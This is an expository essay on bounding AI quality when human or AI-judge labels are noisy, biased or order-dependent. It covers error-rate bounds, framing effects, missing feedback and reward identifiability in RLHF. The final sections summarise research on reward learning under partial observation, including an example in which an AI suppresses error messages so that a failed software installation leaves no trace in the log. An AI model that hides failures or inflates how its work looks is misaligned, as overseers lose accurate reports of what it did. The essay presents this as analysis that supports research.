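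Suppose the developer knows b but has only a rough idea of a. If a is between 0.1 and 0.5, the true share is between 0.83 and 0.91. If a could be anything, the range is 0 to 0.92. The lower end is 0 because, at a = 0.90, the labels are consistent with every output being bad. The approval rate rules out higher values of a, since labelers who approve 98% of good outputs and more than 90% of bad ones would approve more than 90% overall.

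Bad outputs show up in the data only when labelers reject them. If labelers miss a fraction a of bad outputs, and we ignore false rejections, each bad output they catch represents 1/(1 − a) bad outputs in total. That is about 1.4 if they miss 30% and ten if they miss 90%.

False rejections matter too. Near the values above, raising b by one percentage point changes the answer seven or eight times as much as raising a by one point. But labelers reject only 10% of outputs, which limits how large b can be. A developer who knows that a = 0.30 and knows nothing about b still gets a range of 0.86 to 1. That range is 14 points wide, compared with 92 points for a developer who knows b and nothing about a. Not knowing a also removes the lower bound, which a safety claim needs.

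Often a developer can defend only upper limits on the two rates. Call them A for false approvals and B for false rejections. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that the sharp bounds are then

$$\max\left(0,\frac{q-A}{1-A}\right) \;\le\; p \;\le\; \min\left(1,\frac{q}{1-B}\right)$$

With A = 0.5 and B = 0.02, the range is 0.80 to 0.92.

Some reasonable-sounding assumptions tell us little about p. Assuming that labelers approve good outputs at least as often as bad ones doesn't narrow the range of p at all, because the two approval rates could be equal. The labels would then have nothing to do with quality, and p could be anything from 0 to 1. Under this assumption, any method that always reports an interval, and whose interval contains the true share at least 95% of the time whatever the truth, must report the whole range from 0 to 1 at least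 90% of the time. Requiring labelers to be strictly better than chance adds almost nothing, because they could be only slightly better. For example, a = 0.85 and b = 0.05 would put the true share at one half.

### Where the error rates come from

Lee and colleagues estimate the two rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both the AI judge and humans have graded. In one of their examples, about 200 such answers are enough for a 95% confidence interval narrower than 0.1. They treat the human grades as correct, which is reasonable for checking an AI judge. When the human grades are biased, the calibration set needs grades from a more trustworthy source.

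The correction also becomes sensitive to small errors when labelers are barely better than chance, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. With a = 0.85 and b = 0.05, the denominator is 0.10, so a one-point error in the approval rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected estimate. The same paper notes that reusing error rates for a different AI means assuming that the judge makes the same errors on its outputs. Training could easily make that assumption false.

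Medical statisticians face similar problems. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) uses limits on test accuracy to bound how many people had COVID-19 early in the pandemic. Its bounds ruled out a flu-like death rate fairly early. The paper avoids limits on a test's predictive value, such as the share of positive results that are correct, because that share depends on how common the infection is. The same caution applies to AI outputs. If raters approve 90% of outputs, then assuming that at least 95% of approved outputs are good implies that at least 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, of all outputs are good.

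The two error rates may also be linked. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) considers tests whose accuracy researchers know only from comparison with another imperfect test. Only certain pairs of error rates fit the evidence, so treating each rate's range separately gives needlessly wide bounds on prevalence.

Under strong assumptions, a developer can estimate both rates without any correct labels. *Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces* (Reeve and Kabán, 2019) builds on a 2013 method that does this. The method assumes that a is the same for all bad outputs, that b is the same for all good ones, and that some kinds of output are almost certainly bad and others almost certainly good. The lowest approval rate for any kind of output then equals a, and the highest equals 1 − b. If approval ranges from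 30% to 98%, then a = 0.30 and b = 0.02.

People surely miss subtle faults more often than obvious ones. Suppose labelers approve 5% of the obviously bad outputs but most of the subtly bad ones. The method would set a = 0.05 and estimate the true share at 0.91, which could be far too high.

### Adding assumptions one at a time

Deriving a new formula for every combination of assumptions soon becomes impractical. In *Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error*, Finkelstein, Adams and colleagues (2020) instead write the problem as a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. A linear program finds the smallest or largest value of a weighted sum, subject to constraints on other weighted sums.

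The first step is to list every combination of truth and label. With yes-or-no labels there are four, and each has an unknown share:

| | Labelers approve | Labelers reject |
|---|---|---|
| Good output | $\phi_{GA}$ | $\phi_{GR}$ |
| Bad output | $\phi_{BA}$ | $\phi_{BR}$ |

The shares can't be negative, and they must match the data, so the first column adds up to 0.90 and the second to 0.10. The target is the sum of the top row. The software finds the smallest and largest sums that satisfy all the constraints. Every value in between is also possible, so the bounds are sharp.

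Each further assumption adds a constraint. Finkelstein and colleagues give four examples:

- **A0, bounded errors:** wrong labels make up at most a given share of the total. This is the error cap.
- **A1, errors in one direction:** a label may be higher than the truth but never lower. With yes-or-no labels, this sets $\phi_{GR}$ to zero.
- **A2, symmetric errors:** an output that deserves a 3 gets a 2 as often as a 4.
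- **A3, large errors are rarer:** an output that deserves a 3 gets a 4 at least as often as a 5. With yes-or-no labels, labelers must judge at least half of the good outputs correctly, and at least half of the bad ones.

A2 doesn't apply to yes-or-no labels, because each output has only one possible wrong label. On a rating scale, A2 nearly rules out the bias by assumption, since lenient labelers would give too many 4s.

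Limits on a and b fit the same framework. For example, "labelers approve at most half of the bad outputs" becomes

$$\phi_{BA} \;\le\; 0.5\,(\phi_{BA} + \phi_{BR})$$

For the running example with 90% approval, the method gives these ranges:

| Assumptions | Possible share of acceptable outputs |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 |
| A1 | 0 to 0.90 |
| A3 | 0.80 to 1 |
| A0, with a 5% cap | 0.85 to 0.95 |
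| A0 and A1 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| False approval rate at most 50%, false rejection rate at most 2% | 0.80 to 0.92 |
| The same two limits and A0 | 0.85 to 0.92 |

A3 gives a surprisingly tight bound for such a mild assumption. If labelers catch at least half of the bad outputs, there can be at most twice as many bad outputs as rejections, or 20% of all outputs, so the share of good outputs is at least 0.80. But A3 fails when a bias misleads most labelers. If they catch only a quarter of the bad outputs and never reject a good one, 40% of outputs are bad, and the true share of good outputs is 0.60, far below that lower bound.

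Sometimes no set of shares satisfies every constraint, which means the assumptions contradict the data. For example, if labelers approve at least 95% of good outputs and at least 95% of bad ones, their overall approval rate can't be 90%. Assumptions that fit the data can still be false. All the ranges in the table come from the same data, so we can't use those data to choose between rows. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest loosening a constraint gradually to see how fast the bounds widen, which at least shows how much a conclusion depends on that constraint.

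Finkelstein and colleagues also add causal constraints. In one example, the true score ranges from 0 to 5, and they assume that a background factor affects the label only through that score. Without any limit on the errors, this strong assumption narrows the average true score only to between 0.31 and 4.69, which is still nearly the whole scale.

### Feedback that most users never give

Linear programming can also help with missing labels. Most chatbot users never rate an answer, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, bound the average opinion of all users by having a language model read the conversations, including unrated ones.

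In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 users say they are satisfied, 100 say they are not, and 600 don't respond. With no assumption about the silent users, between 30% and 90% of all users are satisfied. A language model then reads every conversation and records whether the conversation solved the user's problem. It answers yes for 80% of the satisfied raters, 20% of the dissatisfied ones and 40% of the silent users.

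The crucial assumption is that, among equally satisfied users, the model's answers don't depend on who leaves a rating. The rates of 80% and 20% then hold for silent users too, and the error-rate formula gives the share of them who are satisfied:

$$\frac{0.40 - 0.20}{1 - 0.20 - 0.20} = \frac{1}{3}$$

That is 200 people, so half of the 1,000 users are satisfied, compared with three quarters of those who left a rating. The model's answers can be wrong quite often, as long as they are wrong in the same way for both groups.

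Here the answer is a single number because the problem has two unknowns and two equations. With ratings from 1 to 5 and a yes-or-no question for the model, there are more unknowns than equations, so the answer is a range. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong find the ends of that range with two linear programs.

A test of the method used 3,300 customer-service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com, which annotators had rated from 1 to 5. Language models playing customers determined who would leave a rating. The average width of the range fell from 2.05 points to 0.23. Specific yes-or-no questions about whether the conversation had resolved the issue worked best, with an average width of 0.16. Asking a model to imitate the particular customer worked less well, partly because the answers can reflect personality traits that also affect who leaves a rating.

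The reduction is impressive, but real users may violate the assumption more badly than simulated ones, and nobody can test it directly when the ratings are really missing. In the invented example, suppose the model answers yes for 35% of the dissatisfied silent users, perhaps because they are more polite than the dissatisfied raters. Then only about 37% of all users are satisfied, but the method would still give 50%. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong provide a sensitivity analysis that widens the range according to how large a violation the analyst thinks possible. Their method also estimates users' average opinion rather than quality, so if users like flattery, even a perfect estimate will reflect that.

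### Training on noisy preferences

A developer who trains an AI on comparisons needs a single policy, so researchers who study noisy preferences instead assume a model of the errors, infer the preferences behind the labels, and train on those preferences.

The simplest model gives every label the same chance ε of flipping. If a labeler would prefer answer A with probability s without any flips, the observed probability is

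$$(1-\varepsilon)\,s + \varepsilon\,(1-s)$$

This is the error-rate equation with both error rates equal to ε. Two variants of direct preference optimization, cDPO and rDPO, assume a fixed error rate of this kind.

If the assumption is right, noise in the labels does little harm to the trained model. Im and Li study training in a simplified setting where the examples form two clusters, one for each correct answer. They prove that, with enough data and well-separated clusters, the trained model's error stays close to zero until the flip rate approaches one half.

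When labels are biased, assuming a fixed flip rate ε can make the inference worse. In the earlier example, labelers picked the flattering answer 62% of the time. If ε = 0.3, the inferred preference for flattery is 80%. Correcting for a fixed flip rate below one half never reverses a majority and makes it look larger, even when the majority is wrong.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the flip rate vary from case to case. They estimate it from the length of the two answers, how predictable their wording is, and the gap between their scores under the model in training. Where the estimate exceeds one half, training can favour the answer that labelers rejected. This is the right response to systematic bias if the estimate is accurate, and their guarantee also depends on that accuracy.

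But the estimate comes from the same labels. A 62% majority fits a true preference of 80% with a flip rate of 0.3 just as well as a true preference of 20% with a flip rate of 0.7. Only the assumed form of the flip model and the details of training can favour one over the other. Xu and colleagues also assume that noise usually comes from outside factors such as distraction, rather than from unsound judgement. Their length measures are the same whichever answer is longer, so the model cannot use them to represent a labeler who errs only when the better answer is shorter.

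*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) finds a similar problem with methods that estimate an AI judge's biases from its own labels. For most biases, the correction reflects only what the analyst assumed beforehand. The exception is a preference for whichever answer comes first, which the analyst can detect by swapping the order of the answers.

Manski and Horowitz (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, raised a related objection to robust statistics, which looks for estimates that errors cannot change much. They saw no clear reason to report a single estimate of a target that the data and assumptions don't identify. The objection is weaker for training, since a developer has to deploy one policy or none. But the developer can still report how much that policy's quality depends on the noise model.

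Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate how often an AI fails by combining a few human labels with many from an AI judge. They use the human labels to set a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then report the most likely failure rate within those ranges. Each range has a 75% probability of containing the true error rate. Ranges that miss it bias the result, but the estimates vary less. When they set separate ranges for different levels of judge confidence, the average squared error was up to about 30% lower than with the best alternative. This compromise makes sense if the human labels are few but trustworthy. If the humans share the judge's bias, the ranges will be wrong too.

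### Learning when the errors could be anything

Learning theorists have a counterpart to the error cap that needs no model of the errors. An adversary looks through a clean training set and replaces up to a share η of the examples with anything. The learner then produces a classifier, a rule that sorts new cases into two groups. The theorists ask how often this classifier will be wrong on clean cases.

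*Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best achievable error is about η. The earlier two-world argument shows why no method can always do better. Suppose 10% of cases are identical, and half of them are labelled "acceptable" and half "unacceptable". If up to 5% of all examples may be corrupt, either label could be the correct one for all of these cases. A method that always gives them the same answer risks being wrong on the full 10%, while one that tosses a coin for each case will be wrong on 5% on average, whichever label is correct.

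Choosing the rule that best fits the training data can lead to an error of 2η. The true rule disagrees with at most a share η of the corrupted data, so the best-fitting rule does too. But the best-fitting rule's disagreements could all be with clean examples, and it could also be wrong about every example that the adversary removed. For more than two decades, no one knew whether any method could reach an error of η in general. Blanc showed in 2026 that a randomised classifier can, but the method requires an impractically large search. Klivans and colleagues replace that search with an efficient algorithm, provided that the learner has a tool for finding best-fitting rules. For some families of rules, including linear ones under standard conditions, they don't need this tool.

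This result covers biased labels, since the adversary can choose errors that all lean the same way. But the guarantee applies only if the learner knows a limited family of rules that contains the true one and has a clean sample of unlabelled cases. If 10% of the examples are corrupt instead of 5%, the bound on the error rate doubles. The error rate is an average over all cases, so a classifier with 5% error could make all its mistakes on one rare and dangerous kind of output.

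## Bounds from answers that change with the framing of the question

An error cap has to come from outside the labels, because the labels alone don't show how many of them are wrong. But inconsistent labels do reveal some errors. Suppose a labeler picks answer A over answer B when A appears first, and picks B when B appears first. The labeler can't prefer each answer to the other, so one of the two choices must be wrong. The order of the answers is a frame, a feature of how a question is asked that can change the labeler's choice but not their preference.

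In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018; final version in the *Journal of Political Economy*, 2020) work out how much we can learn about people's preferences from choices that change with the framing. They had economic decisions in mind, but their argument needs only two options and two frames, so it also applies to comparisons of AI answers.

### A worked example

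In their example, an internet company wants to use its customers' data to target advertising. Under an opt-in policy, the company may do so only if a customer gives permission, and 40% do. Under an opt-out policy, it may do so unless the customer objects, and 65% do not. Customers can choose freely under both policies, but the shares differ, so it is unclear what share really want to allow the use of their data.

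Economists usually assume that people prefer whatever they choose. That can't be true of everyone here, because some customers would choose differently under the other policy. Goldin and Reck replace it with four assumptions:

1. The frame does not change preferences. Customers either want the company to use their data or don't, whatever the default is. The season, by contrast, is not a frame for a choice between hot chocolate and ice cream, because people want different things in winter and summer.
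2. Which frame a person sees has nothing to do with how that person would choose. Assigning frames at random guarantees this.
3. People who would choose the same option under both frames prefer that option.
4. The frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction. Here, nobody would allow the use of their data under opt-in but refuse under opt-out.

The company sees each customer under only one policy, so it can't tell which customers are consistent. It can still work out how many are consistent. In the table, t is the share of contrarians, who always do the opposite of the default. The fourth assumption sets t to zero.

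| What the customer would do | Share, with all four assumptions | Share, without the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Allow under both policies | 0.40 | 0.40 − t |
| Refuse under both policies | 0.35 | 0.35 − t |
| Follow the default | 0.25 | 0.25 + t |
| Do the opposite of the default | 0 | t |

With all four assumptions, anyone who gives permission under opt-in would also allow it under opt-out, where the default pushes toward allowing. So 40% of customers allow it under both policies. Likewise, the 35% who object under opt-out would also withhold permission under opt-in. By the third assumption, both groups choose what they prefer. The remaining 25% follow the default, and their choices show nothing about what they want. If none of them want to allow it, the share who do is 0.40. If all of them do, it is 0.65. Writing q₀ and q₁ for the shares who allow it under the two policies, the bounds are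 simply

$$q_0 \;\le\; p \;\le\; q_1$$

To get a single number, the company needs to assume that customers who follow the default have the same preferences, on average, as those who don't. Of the 75% who are consistent, about 53% (0.40/0.75) want to allow it. Under this extra assumption, about 53% of all customers do too.

Dropping the fourth assumption widens the range enormously. Some of the 40% who give permission under opt-in may now be contrarians who would refuse under opt-out. So may some of the 35% who object under opt-out. There can be at most 35% of them, since they all object under opt-out. In that extreme case, only 5% of customers are consistent, and all of them want to allow the use of their data. The other 95% could want anything, so the true share lies between 0.05 and 1. The general formula is

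$$\max(0,\; q_0+q_1-1) \;\le\; p \;\le\; \min(1,\; q_0+q_1)$$

Under these weaker assumptions, even a majority under both frames doesn't establish what most people want. If 55% allowed it under opt-in and 60% under opt-out, the share who want to allow it could be as low as 15%.

The fourth assumption is easy to believe for defaults. A customer who doesn't read the form ends up with the default, and it is hard to see why anyone would avoid an option just because it was the default. It is less clear whether the assumption holds for the order in which two answers appear.

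### What the inconsistent people want

In 2009, the economists Bernheim and Rangel had proposed drawing conclusions only from choices that a person makes consistently. Goldin and Reck point out that researchers usually see each person under only one frame, so they don't know who is consistent. They add that the proposal gives no information about the people whom the frame affects, who are the ones that matter when choosing a frame.

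The four assumptions deal with the first difficulty but not the second. Goldin and Reck use data from a large American health care and insurance firm to show how further assumptions can help with the second. In 1998, the firm began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out, and enrolment rose from 49% to 86%. Given all four assumptions, those figures are the bounds on the share of employees who wanted to enrol. Without the fourth, the bounds are 35% and 100%.

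About 63% of the employees were consistent, and 78% of those preferred to enrol. That 78% may not hold for all employees, because the consistent ones were not typical. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000, and they were also keener to enrol. If consistent employees were keener than the others overall, as this pattern suggests, between 49% and 78% of all employees preferred to enrol. Two more detailed models differ in how they explain why some people resist the default. The estimate is 75% if employees with the same income, age, sex and race want the same things on average whether or not they follow the default, and 69% if people resist the default when they have more to gain from choosing for themselves.

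The same question arises with labelers. If the order of the answers sways only labelers who see little difference between them, the consistent labelers will be the ones with strong views, and the answer most of them prefer may not be the one most of the others prefer.

Another way to learn about inconsistent people is to make some of them consistent. Suppose the internet company simplifies its form, and the share of customers who allow the use of their data rises to 45% under opt-in and falls to 50% under opt-out. The range narrows to between 45% and 50%. The consistent share has risen from 75% to 95%, and a quarter of the 20% who became consistent want to allow the use. A developer might get a similar effect by giving labelers more time. This works only if the extra time just makes labelers less sensitive to the order. If it also leads consistent labelers to change their minds, their earlier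 choices were not reliable either.

### The order of two AI answers

The order of the answers is close to an ideal frame, because changing it leaves the answers themselves unchanged and a developer can easily randomise it. Here q₁ is the share of labelers who choose answer A when it comes first, and q₀ is the share who choose it when it comes second. With all four assumptions, the share who prefer A lies between q₀ and q₁.

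Published studies seldom report both shares for each pair of answers. More often they report F, the share of all comparisons in which people chose whichever answer came first. If each order is equally likely, the average width of the range follows from that:

$$q_1 - q_0 = 2F - 1$$

The largest recent effect is in *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a tool that shows programmers two AI suggestions for the next piece of code, one above the other, in random order. Across 11,604 choices, its 1,642 users picked the first suggestion 86% of the time. By the formula, the range is 72 percentage points wide on average, and at most 28% of the choices would have been the same in either order.

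Part of the reason may be that accepting the first suggestion took one key and accepting the second took two. Chi and colleagues doubt that this explains it, because users took a median of six seconds to accept the first suggestion, too long for a reflex. Goldin and Reck would count such a small extra effort as part of the frame anyway, since it doesn't affect which code the user would rather end up with. Users may also have read the order as advice. In *Grounded Copilot* (2022), an earlier study of a similar tool, programmers assumed that the suggestions were ranked and that the top one was closest to what they wanted. But Copilot Arena ordered its suggestions at random, so the order carried no information about which was better, and it still seems fair to treat it as a frame.

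A more serious problem is that users nearly always ignored both suggestions. The tool served over 4.5 million suggestions. Randomising the order makes the two groups of users comparable when they see the suggestions, but the users in each group who go on to vote may not be comparable. If some users accept a good suggestion only when it comes first and otherwise keep typing, the second assumption fails for the votes. The 28% is therefore a rough figure.

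Other recent studies of human choices found little or no order effect. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares AI systems that hold spoken conversations, people chose the answer shown at the top 49.1% of the time, not significantly different from half. In *SocialArena* (2026), which compares role-playing answers, 43.6% of votes went to option B and 39.2% to option A. These figures measure the effect of order only if each AI system was equally likely to appear in either position. Some of the difference between Copilot Arena and SocialArena may be because Copilot Arena's volunteers were in the middle of their own work, whereas SocialArena's annotators had to justify every choice.

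A figure near 50% could also hide a large effect. If the order led half of the labelers to choose the first answer and the other half to choose the second, F would be exactly 50% even though nobody chose consistently. Something similar happens with AI judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) showed AI judges each pair of answers in both orders, and the judges chose the first position both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second position both times in 4.2%. If human labelers also differ in this way, the fourth assumption fails and a developer needs the wider bounds.

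### What randomising the order achieves

Developers commonly randomise the order of the two answers and pool the results. This keeps the order from favouring either answer overall, but order still affects the pooled results.

Suppose that 21% of labelers choose A in both orders, 7% choose B in both orders, and 72% choose whichever comes first. These figures are invented, but they match Copilot Arena in that the first option wins 86% of comparisons. A wins 93% of comparisons when it comes first and 21% when it comes second, so its pooled share is 57%. Among consistent labelers, however, 75% prefer A. Under the logistic choice model with β = 1, the estimated difference in value would be 0.28 from the pooled figures and 1.10 from the consistent labelers' choices. The share of all labelers who prefer A could be anything from 21% to 93%.

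The pooled share exceeds one half exactly when more of the consistent labelers prefer A than prefer B, even if the fourth assumption fails. But the order effect always pulls it toward one half. Goldin and Reck note that this could change the result of a referendum that needs a supermajority, if officials randomised the wording of the question. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes the extreme case, an AI judge that always picks the first text. Its pooled score is 0.5 in every comparison, whatever its preferences.

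Showing the same labeler both orders would identify the consistent labelers. However, Goldin and Reck warn that the order in which people see the frames can affect their choices, for example if they remember their earlier ones. People also change their minds when nothing about the question has changed. In a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons of AI answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. A developer who blamed every change on the order would therefore overstate its effect. On the other hand, a labeler who tosses a coin will give the same answer in both orders half the time, and under the third assumption, those answers would count as real preferences.

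### Biases that leave no inconsistency

The method depends most on the third assumption, which fails if people make the same mistake under every frame. Goldin and Reck give the example of employees who put too much weight on spending money now. Some of them would decline the pension under either default, although enrolling would serve their long-term goals better. The method counts them as preferring not to enrol. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that in such cases the method is no better than assuming that people prefer what they choose.

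Flattery could have the same effect on labels. In the earlier example, the correct answer was better for everyone, but labelers picked the flattering one 62% of the time. Suppose they pick it 64% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. Under all four assumptions, the share of labelers who prefer the flattering answer is then between 60% and 64%. This range is narrow because the order has little effect on what labelers pick, but it excludes the true share, which is zero.

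A developer could also vary the flattery, showing some labelers an answer that begins with a compliment and others the same answer without it. This would show whether the compliment changes their choices, but not whether the changed choices are mistakes, because the compliment is part of the answer and some people may want it. The first assumption is almost certainly true of order, but it is open to dispute for flattery.

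This applies even more to length, confidence and tone. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) argues that people legitimately differ in how much they value conciseness, empathy and style, and that developers shouldn't treat these differences as errors. It cites a study of two preference datasets, which found that annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples and that fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were plain mistakes. The argument is fair, but it doesn't show that every preference for a confident tone is well considered.

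Recent evidence is mixed on whether people prefer longer answers. In *MTalk-Bench*, people chose the longer spoken answer 56.5% of the time. In *SocialArena*, the longer answer won only 51% of comparisons, but half of the pairs differed by three tokens (short pieces of text) or fewer, which makes a preference for length hard to detect. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) found that users of a Reddit forum about academic life tended to favour concise, informal comments, while the AI judge GPT-5.1 favoured longer, more formal ones. So a developer can't safely apply one correction for length to every kind of question.

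None of these figures separates the effect of length from the effect of content. *Search Arena* (2025) relates more than 12,000 human votes on AI search answers to features such as length and number of citations. It describes its analysis as purely correlational and does not treat the preferred answer as the correct one.

The evidence on confidence and flattery is less direct. Xu, Santosh and Plank say that pairwise comparisons tend to favour assertive or rhetorically striking answers, but they rely on the 2023 survey by Kaufmann and colleagues for this. The flattery experiments by Shapira and colleagues, described earlier, tested reward models, not people. Neither gives a recent estimate of how often human labelers choose a worse answer because it is confident or flattering, and a study of order effects can't supply one.

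### People who may have no preference

The argument so far assumes that everyone prefers one of the two options, but some people whose choices depend on the frame may have no preference. Goldin and Reck trace this view to the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who asked in 1991 whether there are preferences for researchers to elicit. On this view, the 25% of customers who follow the default have no hidden preference, and the range of 0.40 to 0.65 describes nothing real. Goldin and Reck reply that their method is still useful because it gives the share among people who do have preferences, which is 53%.

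Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply the objection to AI training. They draw on decades of research showing that people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and often form a judgement only when asked. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot feedback, they found 44 cases in which a person had given clearly different scores to the same answer. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that the person had no real attitude to the answer in 57% of these cases, and had formed a preference on the spot in 32%. They selected the cases for their inconsistency, so the percentages don't show how common the problem is.

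Their comparison of differently worded prompts is more useful for that. They found pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent in meaning in PluriHarms, a dataset where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. About 71% of the paired ratings differed by 15 points or less, but 17% differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to one request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another.

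Inattention might explain much of this, although Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear cases. They accept that many comparisons involve obvious differences in quality, on which people probably do have stable preferences. This is consistent with the repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where choices that people had marked "slightly better" were so unreliable that the researchers tested their models only on those marked "much better".

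Another reply is that an unstable choice can still be informative. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be reasonable. This makes sense when the contexts bring different legitimate considerations to mind, but less sense when they differ only in wording or order, because the percentage then depends on how often the developer used each version. In the data example, the company could report any figure from 40% to 65% by changing how many customers see each policy.

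Leaving out inconsistent labelers would not be neutral, even if they have no real preferences. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap in scores may be an artefact, since a person who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But the gap does suggest that sensitivity to wording and views about harm are related, so the consistent raters can't stand in for everyone. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves the trained reward model.

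The objection is strongest for matters of taste and much weaker when one answer is wrong. If a person has no preference between two greetings, an AI can use either one. A labeler who wavers between a safe and a dangerous dose of a medicine may also have no settled opinion, but the patient still needs the safe dose. On such questions the third assumption has to be stronger, because consistent labelers must choose the correct answer, not just the one they prefer. A labeler who lacks the relevant information can give the same wrong answer in both orders.

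## The values left open when labelers cannot see everything the AI did

Labelers often see only part of what an AI did. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands and leave only a short log, which people then use to judge the work. Swapping the order of two logs won't reveal an error that is missing from both. To interpret these judgements, a developer must make assumptions about both what labelers think happened and how they choose.

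### When labelers see everything

In reinforcement learning, a state is the complete situation at one moment, including anything the labeler doesn't see. A reward function gives a value to each step from one state to the next. The return function adds up these values over a complete course of behaviour, usually with a discount for later steps.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what unlimited data of various kinds can reveal about rewards. One result covers labelers who compare complete courses and choose by the logistic formula, with returns as the values. A developer who knows β and every choice probability exactly can then recover the return function up to a constant.

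The proof inverts the formula to turn each choice probability into a difference between two returns. These differences determine the returns up to a constant, and that constant doesn't change which policy is best.

The rewards for individual steps remain ambiguous. Suppose the AI gets 5 extra points for opening a file and loses 5 for closing it, and it always closes the file before finishing. The total is the same as with no points for either step. The general version is potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by

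$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. Along any course, each state's number enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the number for the starting state. If all starting states have the same number, every return changes by the same amount. Comparisons also leave open the rewards for steps that can never happen. Neither ambiguity matters while the AI stays in the same environment, because all the compatible reward functions recommend the same policies.

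This guarantee depends on labelers making mistakes at exactly the rate that the logistic formula predicts. Labelers who always picked the better course would reveal only a ranking, which doesn't show whether the middle of three courses is better than an even gamble between the best and the worst. So in this theory, noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones. That is an odd basis for a guarantee, and Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the precise form of the noise.

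An ambiguity can also become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to either of two results with equal probability. Somebody who infers rewards from a person's behaviour learns at most the average reward of the two results, and rewards of 4 and 4 have the same average as rewards of 0 and 8. If the second result becomes 90% likely in a new environment, the averages are 4 and 7.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for rewards learned from behaviour, the expected reward in the new environment could be anything wherever the probabilities have changed. Comparisons of complete courses avoid this problem because labelers see which result occurred. But the comparisons contain no information about the reward of a step that was impossible in training, and such a step may become possible later.

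People also may not judge by returns. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two short clips of a fast car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward so far, but most people would surely prefer the second. The paper proposes that people judge by regret, which is how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. In a simple grid-based game, regret predicted people's choices better than returns did.

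With unlimited comparisons based on regret, a developer can provably recover a reward function that has the right best policies. This can fail if people judge clips by total reward instead, for example when tasks vary in length. Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, but it may change whether the AI should finish quickly or keep going. This objection to total reward is weaker for the complete courses of action considered here, because regret and total reward give the same comparison when two courses start in the same state and the environment is predictable.

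### Rewarding what looks good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, keep the logistic formula but drop the assumption that labelers see everything. On seeing an observation o, such as a log, the labeler forms a belief B(s | o), which gives the probability of each course s. (From here on, s stands for a whole course.) The labeler then judges the observation by its expected return:

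$$V(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

Here G(s) is the true return of course s. Differences in V take the place of differences in value in the logistic formula.

Standard RLHF ignores labelers' beliefs, so it learns how good each course of action looks and trains the AI to look as good as possible. Lang and colleagues prove that this can go wrong in two ways. In deceptive inflation, the AI looks better and labelers overestimate its work more than they would overestimate the best policy's. In overjustification, the AI sacrifices real value and labelers underestimate its work less than they would underestimate the best policy's. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was good, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

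The theorem assumes that each course always produces the same observation. It shows that if one policy looks best to labelers but another is truly best, the first must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. "Deceptive" here implies nothing about the AI's intentions. A policy's apparent value is its true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The policy that looks best can therefore have a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the other only if labelers overestimate it more or underestimate it less. The argument also covers direct preference optimization.

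If labelers knew the AI's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about its consequences, their mistakes about individual courses would average out for that policy, which would remove the problem. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. It is especially hard to achieve during training, because the policy keeps changing.

### Two software installations

In the paper's first example, an AI installs graphics drivers and can then install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics cards. The drivers are worth 1 point. Installing CUDA adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The AI can also suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. Hiding a failure this way subtracts 1 more point.

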